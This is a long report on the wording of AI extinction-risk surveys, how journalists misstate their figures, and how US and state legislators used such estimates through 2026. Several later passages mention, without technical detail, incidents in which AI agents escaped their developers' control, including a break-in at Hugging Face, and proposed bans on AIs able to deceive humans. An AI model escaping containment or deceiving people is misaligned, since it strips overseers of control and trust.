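Grace and colleagues are more cautious in their paper, saying that a similar effect might apply to their respondents to some extent, though technical training might reduce it. The institute listed better ways to elicit low probabilities among its next research topics in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, where XPT is its abbreviation for the tournament. As of early December 2026, no replication with the public or with AI researchers seems to have been published. A replication would be easy to add to ESPAI, which already assigns versions of its questions at random.

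### The one thing that worries researchers most

A 2024 survey by researchers at University College London seems at first to contradict ESPAI. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers and analysed 4,260 replies. (Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts gives 4%, which matches the number of replies analysed.) One question was open-ended: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%. The most common categories were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

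Asking people what worries them most is different from asking them how likely a risk is. If asked what worries them most about their house, many homeowners will mention the roof or the mortgage. The same people may put the chance of a serious fire at 1% and buy insurance against it. A researcher can believe that AI has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe and still worry most about misinformation, because it is already here or because she thinks she can do something about it.

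Neither figure limits what the other can be. If every researcher put the probability of extinction at 5%, the share naming it as their main worry could still be zero. If 3% of researchers were certain of extinction and the rest thought it impossible, 3% might name it as their main worry, but the median probability would be zero.

ESPAI's 2023 respondents gave a median of 5% to extinction or a similar disaster, but as a group they rated other AI risks as more concerning. A sample of 1,345 of them rated how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information came top, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh when the scenarios were ranked by extreme concern.

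American polls show the same split among the public. In one poll by Rethink Priorities (2024), the median respondent put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at around 15%. A 2023 YouGov poll instead let people choose up to three likely causes of extinction, and about 17% chose AI while 55% chose nuclear war.

The 3% also depends partly on how the researchers sorted answers into 51 categories. They counted existential risk separately from "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). Together, these five categories cover between 4% and 12% of answers, depending on how many answers fell into more than one. Merging related categories would still not make extinction the leading concern, because everyday worries would grow too. O'Donovan and colleagues put nearly a quarter of answers under some form of misuse or overuse.

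People's main worries about AI also varied with whether they thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable. About 5% of those who thought it was worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. ESPAI's general question removes this source of disagreement by having everyone assume that such machines will exist.

O'Donovan and colleagues criticise ESPAI for treating AI researchers as people with privileged knowledge of the future, and for asking for probabilities that hide how uncertain and varied their views are. With an open question, nobody mentions extinction merely because it was on the form, so their results are good evidence that few AI researchers would raise extinction first. They also suggest that researchers see AI as a "normal" technology, but the 3% alone isn't enough to support that, since it leaves out people's second-ranked worries.

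### What a reader can still infer

AI Impacts asked four questions about extinction or similar outcomes in 2023, and the median answer was never below 5%. It concludes only that the typical respondent gave at least a 5% chance to something of that kind. This held when the cause, deadline and layout changed, but it is less certain to hold on a different scale, because all four questions required percentages. The median has also varied under the same wording. When other researchers put the five-outcome question to authors from two of the same conferences in 2019, the median for the worst outcome was 2%.

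That is enough to reject the claim that AI researchers all regard the danger as negligible, but not to choose between 2%, 5% and 10%. A policy that makes sense at only one of those figures needs better support than a survey median.

If a question's wording stays the same, changes in the forecast from year to year are more trustworthy than the forecast itself, because the wording should distort each year's answers in a similar way. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast for machines that can do every task moved 13 years closer, which is less than the 17-year gap between the two answer formats. The shift still looks real, because even the format with the later forecast in 2023 gave 34 years, compared with 37 years for the combined forecast in 2022.

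In 2023, a single survey produced estimates of both 5% and 10% in the same month. An official who receives 5% in one briefing and 10% in the next should therefore compare the questions before assuming that expert opinion has changed.

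## What do journalists get wrong when they report the numbers?

Officials need to read two survey questions to compare them, but news stories usually leave the questions out. Most stories about ESPAI print a correct figure but describe it incorrectly. Journalists and essayists have misread the statistic, shortened the description of the event, left out the date and misreported who answered.

### What the 5% became

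The median of 5% dominated coverage of the 2023 survey. Scientific American described the headlines of early January 2024 as "variations on one theme", namely that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

The technology news site Decrypt mistook the median for a head count when it wrote that only around 5% of researchers felt there was a high chance of extinction. The median can stay the same while the share of researchers who see a high chance rises. In two earlier surveys, from 2016 and 2022, the median for an "extremely bad" outcome was 5%, but the share of respondents who gave that outcome at least a 50% chance rose from 3% to 9%, according to AI Impacts.

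IT Brew, a news site for IT workers, called the 5% an "average estimate". The 5% was the median, which statisticians sometimes class as an average, but most readers take "average" to mean the mean. For the question IT Brew was describing, the mean was 16.2%.

Gizmodo's headline, *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, suggests that the researchers agreed on a figure, but they disagreed widely, and more than a third gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance. The article described the 5% as the chance that AI becomes uncontrollable and wipes out humanity, but the survey question closest to that description, on loss of control, had a median of 10%. Gizmodo also reported that roughly half of the optimists gave extinction a "non-zero" chance, when roughly half was the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. A caption said that "some researchers"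 gave loss of control at least a 10% chance, although about half of those who answered that question did.

The headline exaggerated how much the researchers agreed, and the other three errors understated their concern. An editor who checks only for alarmism would miss most of them.

### Extinction, with no date

ESPAI's direct questions covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, but IT Brew and Gizmodo mentioned only extinction. AI Impacts thinks the difference is unimportant for many purposes, but warns that "extinction" may bring different causes to mind. An official who hears the word might think of engineered diseases and turn to the health ministry. Disempowerment could mean that people survive but permanently lose control of their governments and economies, which a health ministry can do little about.

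Journalists can also change the conditions attached to a probability. The Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) reported that most respondents saw at least a 5% chance of an extinction-level event if AI became smarter than humans. "Most" and "at least" are better than a flat 5%, but the direct questions about extinction did not ask anyone to assume that such machines would exist. ESPAI's general question did include an assumption of that kind, but it asked about "extremely bad" outcomes. The Examiner combined the condition from one question with the event from another. It also gave 2047 as the date by which AI would have an even chance of outperforming people on all 39 sample tasks in the survey, but that date is for machines that can do *every* task better and more cheaply than people.

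IT Brew and Gizmodo both reported the 5% without a time period and placed it near forecasts that AI would write hit songs and bestsellers within a few years, so a reader could easily assume that extinction was about as close. Two of the three direct questions had no deadline, and the third allowed 100 years. Reports of individual estimates can have the same problem. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compared an Anthropic researcher's figure of over 10% within a decade with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20%, for which it gave no period.

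### Half of AI researchers

The most widely repeated claim from any ESPAI survey, that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction, is based on the answers of 162 people.

In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts emailed about 4,271 people who had published the year before at two large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. It received 738 responses, some of them incomplete, a response rate of 17%. Each participant saw only a random subset of the questions, as *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) explains. The general question about long-run outcomes got 559 answers. The question about the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similar disempowerment got 149 answers, with a median of 5%. The version about "human inability to control" advanced AI got 162 answers, with a median of 10%, and 81 of those answers were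 10% or more.

Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, made the result famous in "The A.I. Dilemma", a talk he gave with Aza Raskin before the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. According to the transcript in The Singju Post, he said 50% of AI researchers believed there was at least a 10% chance that humans would "go extinct from our inability to control AI". He asked whether his listeners would board a plane if half the engineers who built it thought it had a 10% chance of crashing.

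Harris could fairly report the median as "half", because if the middle answer is 10%, at least half of the answers are 10% or higher. But he was wrong to leave out disempowerment and to treat 162 respondents as representative of the whole field.

Harris and Raskin then wrote a New York Times essay with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (2023), which opened with the same aeroplane. It restored the words about disempowerment but introduced other mistakes. It described a survey of "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies" and attributed the 10% to "half of those surveyed". More than 700 people did take part, but fewer than a quarter of them answered this question. AI Impacts had chosen the participants because they had published at a conference, regardless of their eminence or employer. The essay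 also mentioned only "future A.I. systems" and not the loss of control over them, which made its wording closer to the question whose median was 5%.

A month later, the physicist Max Tegmark compared AI to an incoming asteroid in a Time magazine article, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023). He wrote that half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and later in the article he changed this to "half of all AI researchers".

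| Version | Who gave at least 10% | Cause | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey question, 2022 | 81 of the 162 who answered it | Human inability to control AI | Extinction or similar disempowerment |
| Harris's talk | Half of AI researchers | Human inability to control AI | Extinction |
| Harari and colleagues | Half of over 700 | Future AI systems | Extinction or similar disempowerment |
| Tegmark | Half of all AI researchers | AI | Extinction |

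Other writers copied these versions without checking the survey. The South African technology site Stuff (2023) repeated the essay's mention of both "700 AI academics" and the engineers, and Futurism quoted Tegmark's sentence.

The analogies added some errors. A plane lands or crashes within hours, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, but the 2022 questions about extinction had no deadline and nobody can calculate the answer. Harris's analogy also reports the views of only half the engineers, and it leaves out that a quarter of respondents to the general question gave the worst outcome 0%.

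Journalists could have made a more accurate claim. Of the 559 researchers who answered the general question, 48% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. "Nearly half of the researchers who answered" would have been almost as striking as "half of all AI researchers".

### The 4% rebuttal

In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Mathias Sundin, who writes for Warp News, tried to correct the claim. He divided the 162 answers by the 4,271 people contacted and concluded that the question's response rate was 4%. He also divided them by the 738 respondents, which gave 22%, and called that low too.

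Both calculations count people who never saw the question as having refused to answer it. If a pollster interviews 1,000 people and asks a random 250 of them about immigration, the other 750 have not refused to answer. AI Impacts chose at random who would see each question, so the relevant response rate is close to that of the whole survey, 17%. AI Impacts has not published the exact rate for this question, but few people skipped questions in the very similar 2023 survey. On average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, and 90% answered even the most skipped question.

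AI Impacts is partly to blame for the confusion. Its 2022 page mentioned the random subsets, but gave only the medians for the two extinction questions, not the number of people who answered each. Katja Grace has since called the write-up "terse" and suggested this may have contributed to the misunderstandings.

A small random group makes the result less precise. With 162 answers, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, so if all the respondents had seen the question, the share giving at least 10% could plausibly have been from 42% to 58%. In 2023, a larger group of 661 people answered the same question, and 51% of them gave at least 10%.

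Several of Sundin's other criticisms hold up. He noticed that Harari and colleagues gave the wrong number of respondents and misdescribed them. He also pointed out that campaigners had chosen the question with the higher median, and that respondents to the general question gave an extremely good outcome a higher average probability (24%) than an extremely bad one (14%). To show how easily the survey could produce the opposite headline, he offered "50 percent chance that AI leads to paradise!" as a summary. That figure seems to add the average probabilities of the "extremely good" and "on balance good" outcomes, which would mean counting a merely good outcome as paradise.

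He also objected that nobody has a design for superintelligent AI, and compared the survey to asking the Wright brothers about the safety of a jumbo jet. This is a good reason not to treat the 10% as an engineering estimate, but it doesn't make the danger smaller, because people who can't foresee a design can't rule out faults in it.

Sundin's title overstates his evidence. He showed that the survey could not establish what half of all AI researchers believe, but he did not show that half of them don't hold the reported view.

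### A "nuclear-level catastrophe"

In April 2023 several news outlets reported that about a third of researchers feared AI could cause a "nuclear-level catastrophe". The figure came from a survey that did not ask for a probability.

In May and June 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 had written at least two papers in the field's main venues within three years. The published percentages cover only these 327, about 5% of the researchers who met that standard.

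Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree with a series of statements. One statement was that it is "plausible" that "decisions made by AI or machine learning systems" could lead this century to a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of those who took a side, 36% agreed or weakly agreed, which is at most about 118 people.

The scale had no neutral option, and respondents were instructed to choose a side if they had even a slight preference, so some of the 36% may have been close to undecided. Someone who puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 1% could also reasonably call it plausible. The 36% therefore isn't comparable to ESPAI's 48%, which is the share of respondents who gave a probability of at least 10%.

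But some respondents told Michael and colleagues that "all-out nuclear war" was too strong and they would have agreed with a milder statement, so the researchers concluded that 36% probably understates how many people are seriously concerned about the harm AI could do. Other respondents disliked the word "decisions" because people choose how to train and use AI systems.

The phrase in the headlines was a short title that Michael and colleagues used to save space in their figures: "AI decisions could cause nuclear-level catastrophe". Respondents saw only the full statement. But Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) used the short title in its widely read *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*. It credited the original survey, but wrote that "only 36% feel" AI decisions could cause such a catastrophe. This wording left out "plausible" and "this century", which were in the full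 statement, although HAI still noted in the chart that the figure included weak agreement.

Journalists soon dropped the word "could" and also misidentified the respondents. Bove's *A.I. could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'* (2023), in Fortune, credited that view to "a third of researchers" in its headline and later described the respondents as "the Stanford researchers surveyed". Stanford did not run the survey or employ most of the respondents. Futurism also credited the survey to Stanford. Gizmodo's *A bunch of AI researchers* described the respondents as AI researchers "all over the world", although 58% were in the United States.

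Fox News used a stronger verb in the headline of Koberg's *Researchers predict artificial intelligence could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'* (2023). The trade site Electronic Specifier, using material from a company that sells internet privacy software, opened by saying that more than a third of experts "believe that AI will cause" the catastrophe within this century. It later printed nearly the whole statement, with "possible" in place of "plausible", so an attentive reader could see that the opening was wrong.

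The Jerusalem Post misunderstood the survey's comparison to nuclear war. It asked how AI could lead to "a nuclear catastrophe" and noted that the survey had not explained this. The survey used nuclear war only as a measure of how bad the event would be, so respondents who agreed might have had in mind a pandemic or the collapse of a power grid.

### More accurate reports

Some journalists reported the same surveys accurately. In a New York Times column reposted in Friendly Letter's *Ezra Klein on AI*, Klein printed the whole loss-of-control question and wrote that "the median reply was 10 percent", so readers knew the cause, the event and the statistic. However, he used the higher of two available numbers and did not mention in that passage that the broader question had a median of 5%.

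The television presenter Lester Holt used the better-supported figure when he interviewed Harris and Raskin for NBC. According to the transcript in *Video Link*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he said that nearly half of the researchers in a survey saw at least a 10% chance that AI could "eventually" lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. This matches the 48% result, and by saying "eventually" he let viewers know that the question had no deadline.

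Campaigners can be careful with the numbers too. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, uses the survey's wording for the outcome when it reports the 48%. Its one mistake is calling the respondents conference "attendees", when AI Impacts had invited authors.

Headlines can overstate doubts about a survey as easily as they overstate its alarming results. Scientific American explained that the 2023 result meant half of respondents gave a probability of 5% or more, and it quoted the phrase about disempowerment. But its headline was "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks". The article reported that some researchers suspected bias, and its subheading said only that the survey "may have been biased".

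These examples don't show how common each mistake is, because they are not a random sample of coverage. Scientific American's remark about the January headlines is one reporter's impression. Counting the mistakes would require checking a collection of articles against the questionnaires.

An accurate report can be short. A journalist writing about the 2023 survey could say that 15% of the AI researchers contacted replied, and that half of those who replied gave at least a 5% chance that AI will at some point cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

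## How have legislators and government agencies used the numbers?

Politicians have mostly used estimates of extinction risk from AI to argue that the subject is urgent, and seldom to decide how strict a rule should be. They also tend to quote a figure from one famous scientist instead of a survey. The main exceptions are official reports, whose writers had more time than legislators do at hearings.

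### Washington in 2023

Senators and witnesses used words rather than percentages to describe the dangers of AI at the first prominent Senate hearing on the subject, on 16 May 2023. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology, reminded Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, that he had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal guessed that Altman had been thinking of jobs, and Altman replied about jobs. After Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, told the senators that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman said he feared that his industry would do significant harm to the world.

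Altman's old sentence used "probably" in ranking AI above other threats. Readers can't tell from it whether he thought the chance of disaster was 1% or 50%, and this exchange didn't clarify that.

The witnesses also disagreed about remedies. Altman wanted a new agency to license the most capable AI systems. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI, with stricter rules for riskier uses. A probability estimate would not have settled whether the technology itself needs a licence.

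In July the subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Amodei warned of a "substantial risk" that within two to three years AI would be able to supply the missing steps in a large-scale biological attack. He gave no percentage, but he named an event and a period, so people could check his warning later. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. This does not confirm his warning, but it is a better test than any estimate of extinction has had.

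Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" that autumn. The one on 6 December covered "doomsday scenarios". The attendees included Bengio, Russell and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers expect superhuman AI to be fatal unless its developers change course. The sceptics included the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who has long argued that fears of extinction are overblown, and the technology investor Martin Casado.

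In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a policy roadmap based on the forums. Its best-known recommendation was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence. The four senators also asked Senate committees to assess how likely artificial general intelligence is and how large its risks would be, and to base policy on the result. It is right to assess the probability before setting policy, but no committee seems to have published such an assessment since.

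### Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20%

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, put a probability of extinction into a bill. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction of large AI data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. One of the bill's findings, which set out the sponsors' reasons, lists ten statements or plans by prominent people, including Hinton's "10 to 20 percent chance [for artificial intelligence] to wipe us out". The findings do not cite a survey. A House version, published by Ocasio-Cortez's House office (2026), includes the same quotation.

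Sanders gave no period for the figure. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported in September that Hinton meant extinction within three decades.

The bill's terms don't depend on Hinton's figure. The moratorium would end once new laws required federal approval of AI products, shared the economic gains with workers, and stopped new data centres from raising electricity bills or harming the climate. Most of the ten entries are about jobs, wealth or surveillance. Hinton's is the only one that gives a chance of human extinction, and it adds seriousness to a case that rests mainly on other harms.

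Sanders used the figure again on 29 April, at a public discussion on Capitol Hill with four researchers he had invited. He asked whether people like Hinton were "exaggerating" when they gave a 10 to 20% chance that AI would wipe out humanity. The transcript is in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

The physicist Max Tegmark replied that they were "sugarcoating it" and put the risk at a lot more than 20% if companies went ahead without regulation. David Krueger of the University of Montreal put it above 50% if governments did nothing. Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, agreed that the danger was real but gave no number. He said that nobody has scientific evidence of a practical way to keep superintelligence safe. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University said that uncertainty about the risks was one reason international cooperation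 was weak.

This was a poor way to collect estimates. Sanders named a figure first, which may have anchored the answers, and asked only whether it was too high. Tegmark had already organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, and Krueger had initiated that year's one-sentence statement on extinction risk. Their estimates also assumed no regulation, so they are not forecasts of what will happen if Congress acts.

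Krueger added a point that Sanders had left out. Multiple surveys, he said, showed that "most AI experts", meaning people who publish in the top venues, saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equally bad. The 2023 ESPAI only partly supports this. It asked four questions about such outcomes, and a majority (51%) gave at least 10% on only one, which was about losing control of AI.

### Why one person's figure travels further than a survey

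The bill and the panel suggest that Hinton's estimate has displaced the surveys in political debate. Sanders quoted several individuals and two open letters in his opening remarks that evening, but no survey. A senator can say who Hinton is in a few words and invite him to a meeting, while presenting ESPAI's results requires explaining the sample, the wording and the median.

A politician who cites a single expert is also choosing which estimate to present. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists estimates ranging from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to the AI pioneer Yann LeCun's view that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. A politician can find a respected expert to support almost any position in that range. ESPAI's median of 5% is lower than Hinton's estimate, so a campaigner for strict rules has a reason to cite Hinton regardless of the quality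 of the evidence.

Axios reports that Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates these probabilities is "just making a wild guess", but the bill presents his figure of 10 to 20% without any such caveat. According to Krueger, Hinton's own view is closer to 50%, and he gives a lower figure to account for other experts' opinions. If so, the 10 to 20% is an informal average of expert opinion, and nobody else knows whose opinions he included or how much weight he gave each one.

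The evidence that Hinton's figure displaced the surveys is still limited, since proving it would require showing that politicians would otherwise have cited them. The two can also appear together, as in Krueger's answer, which used the survey as evidence that Hinton is not alone in his view.

### Over 10% within a decade

In September 2026 a new estimate of the risk from AI reached Washington within a few days. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic after four months, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, agreed and put the risk at over 10% "within the next decade". He also said the risk from present models is low, according to Common Dreams.

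The two statements are easy to confuse, but Coxon described what his colleagues believe about the period to around 2030, while Hubinger gave his own estimate for the period to about 2036.

The warnings prompted politicians of both parties to respond within days, as Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) and Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reported. They asked for very different things:

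| Politician | Response to the warnings |
|---|---|
| Senator Mark Kelly, Democrat | Said Washington must "wake up and take this seriously" |
| Senator Ted Cruz, Republican | Pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks" |
| Representative Anna Paulina Luna, Republican | Asked for a special session of Congress on AI |
| Senator Ruben Gallego, Democrat | Proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI |
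| Representative Ted Lieu, Democrat | Promoted his bill to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems |
| Senator Bernie Sanders, independent | Promised a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI |
| Representative Nathaniel Moran, Republican | Asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking" |
| President Donald Trump, Republican | Said he had no concerns about AI causing extinction |

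Trump answered on 10 September, telling reporters, "No, I don't have any" (Business Standard, *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*, 2026). He added that his concern was what would happen if the United States did not "win AI", and that the country led China by about a year. In the following days he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers (CNA, *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI*, 2026) and called the concerns part of a "sick conspiracy" (Reuters, *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*, 2026).

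Trump replied to the risk of extinction by naming another risk, and did not offer a lower probability than Hubinger's. A better estimate of extinction risk alone would therefore probably not have answered him. Officials would also need an estimate of what the country would lose by slowing down. Sanders's critics had made a similar argument in April. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the real threat to AI safety was letting another country set the global standard, and Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reported that he and the investor Marc Andreessen objected to the inclusion of Chinese scientists.

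Sanders then held a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September. The speakers were Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* notes that, unlike Schumer's forums, the one-hour event had no speaker from a leading AI company. A few days later Tegmark asked for an "FDA for AI" (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). The FDA, the US agency that approves medicines, requires manufacturers to show that a drug is safe before they sell it, and a similar regulator for AI could act without an agreed probability of extinction.

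### Did the estimate decide what politicians asked for?

Politicians who took Hubinger's figure seriously made different requests, ranging from a general call to pay attention to a permanent ban. Some spread is natural because politicians differ in ideology and in how much risk they accept, but it means that nobody could have predicted a politician's request from the figure.

The first and strictest proposal was a ban on artificial superintelligence, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, announced on 3 September, five days before Coxon's post. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office, gives no probability of catastrophe. It bases the case for a ban on incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control, and on earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or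 delay development if they could not make their systems safe.

A poll by Data for Progress also found support for the proposal, with 68% of likely voters in favour and 25% against. The firm published it on 9 September, the day after Coxon's resignation post, so most of the interviews probably took place before anyone heard Hubinger's figure, and voters seem to have liked the idea without it.

Legislators can learn more about what to write in a bill from incidents than from probability estimates. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked for new language in a pending AI bill after the Hugging Face break-in (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The break-in had shown that an AI agent could escape the environment its developer had put it in, so he could ask for rules on containment. An estimate of "over 10%" does not identify a fault that a law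 could require companies to fix.

The estimate may not have been what drew attention. Coxon's post contained no percentage, and it drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, also gave no number when he warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Hubinger's figure made it easier for journalists to compare him with Hinton and others, but people were already alarmed by Coxon's post and his decision to give up his job and shares.

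A high estimate can also make policymakers less willing to listen to the forecaster. A senior House Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make "extreme predictions" usually undermine their own credibility. The same lawmaker still supported a select committee on AI, because it would save other committees' staff from having to learn the subject. Lawmakers could therefore support the committee whether or not they accepted Coxon's warning.

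William Lawrence, the Democratic nominee for a House seat in Michigan, said that "even a 5% chance" of certain disasters was too great, and asked for a pause on AI models and data centres. He was using 5% as a level of risk he would refuse to accept, not as an estimate, and that is a legitimate way to use a probability. But he grouped together a bioweapon, authoritarian rule and an AI hacker who wrecks the economy, though these would need different precautions. He also said that AI could be of tremendous benefit, but did not weigh the downsides of a pause.

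### What became of the proposals

Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill on 23 September. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for some violations, and would pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that employees of leading AI companies had endorsed the bill, but that it faced "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress.

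Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* doesn't depend on any particular probability. It defines superintelligence by what a system can do, such as match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists warning signs that the bill would also prohibit, including the ability to deceive humans or to help design biological weapons. Inspectors could test a system for some of these abilities, but not for a 10% chance of extinction.

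Not everyone concerned about superintelligence supported the ban. Roll Call reported that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the risk seriously but preferred "a more measured approach".

Other proposals met political disagreement. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill by mid-September. Four days later, Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, described doubts about the negotiations in the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. OpenAI supported the talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared the result would let the industry police itself.

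The House also had only four days of sittings left before the November elections when the warnings appeared, and its leaders planned to use some of them on a bill about data centres. Dozens of AI bills were already waiting in the two chambers, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Many Democrats spoke of AI regulation as a task for 2027.

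By early December none of the September proposals seems to have become federal law. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, still treats a federal standard as a possible result of the elections. The fastest response came from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order on 18 September to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies. Cappelletti places the order among the proposals that possible presidential candidates were rushing out, so the coming election may explain it as well as the warnings do.

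### State laws use the size of the harm

California and New York have gone further than Congress. Their legislators set thresholds for the harm and described its likelihood in legal terms, without adopting a probability of extinction.

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care to avoid an "unreasonable risk" of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Legislators warned in its findings that future AI could help people create biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, but gave no probability. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He agreed that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted regulation based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, which a survey of expert opinion would not have provided.

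In September 2025 he signed a lighter law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Its findings mention concern about AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, again without a percentage. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

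New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The June version barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of causing at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

Words such as "unreasonable" and "material" still require someone to judge a probability. A court might have to decide whether a 1% chance of 50 deaths is material, a question these laws leave open. Legislators have left that judgment to regulators and judges, who will assess a specific danger from a specific model. This is easier than estimating the chance of human extinction, because engineers can test whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen.

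Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 included a risk estimate in its findings, so no estimate in the text can explain why SB 53's rules were lighter. Industry opposition, the veto of SB 1047 and advice from an expert group that Newsom had convened are better explanations.

### Likelihood in official reports

Official reports have treated likelihood more directly than legislation has. In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published a report on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It concluded that existential risks were almost certain not to materialise within three years, and highly likely not to within the next decade. It called smaller catastrophes, with thousands of British deaths, "not likely" within three years but did not rule them out.

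The committee's wording specifies a time period and separates extinction from smaller disasters, which most politicians' statements don't. British intelligence analysts use a published scale on which "almost certain" means about 95% or more and "highly likely" means about 80 to 90%. If the committee used "highly likely" in that sense, it left a 10 to 20% chance of an existential catastrophe within ten years, which is at least as high as the figure that alarmed Congress in 2026. The committee probably meant a much smaller chance, because it called apocalyptic fears exaggerated, but a reader relying on the scale could not know that.

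This case is the best example of probabilities shaping recommendations. The committee thought existential risk was unlikely, so it gave it lower priority and urged the government not to let distant dangers distract it from nearer ones such as cybercrime and disinformation. It still wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models and an official study of how a catastrophe might come about.

A month later the American firm Gladstone AI published a report that the US State Department had commissioned. Gladstone's staff had spoken to more than 200 people, including employees of the leading AI laboratories. CNN reported that they privately asked some laboratory staff to estimate the chance that an AI incident would cause "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. The estimates ranged from 4% to 20%, and Gladstone warned that they were informal and probably biased.

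That caution was justified, because the report gave a range without a median, and a range can't show whether most answers were near 4% or near 20%. The phrase "global and irreversible effects" could also include outcomes much less severe than extinction. The year ended without such an incident, but this hardly tests the estimates, because even someone who said 20% thought a year without one was 80% likely.

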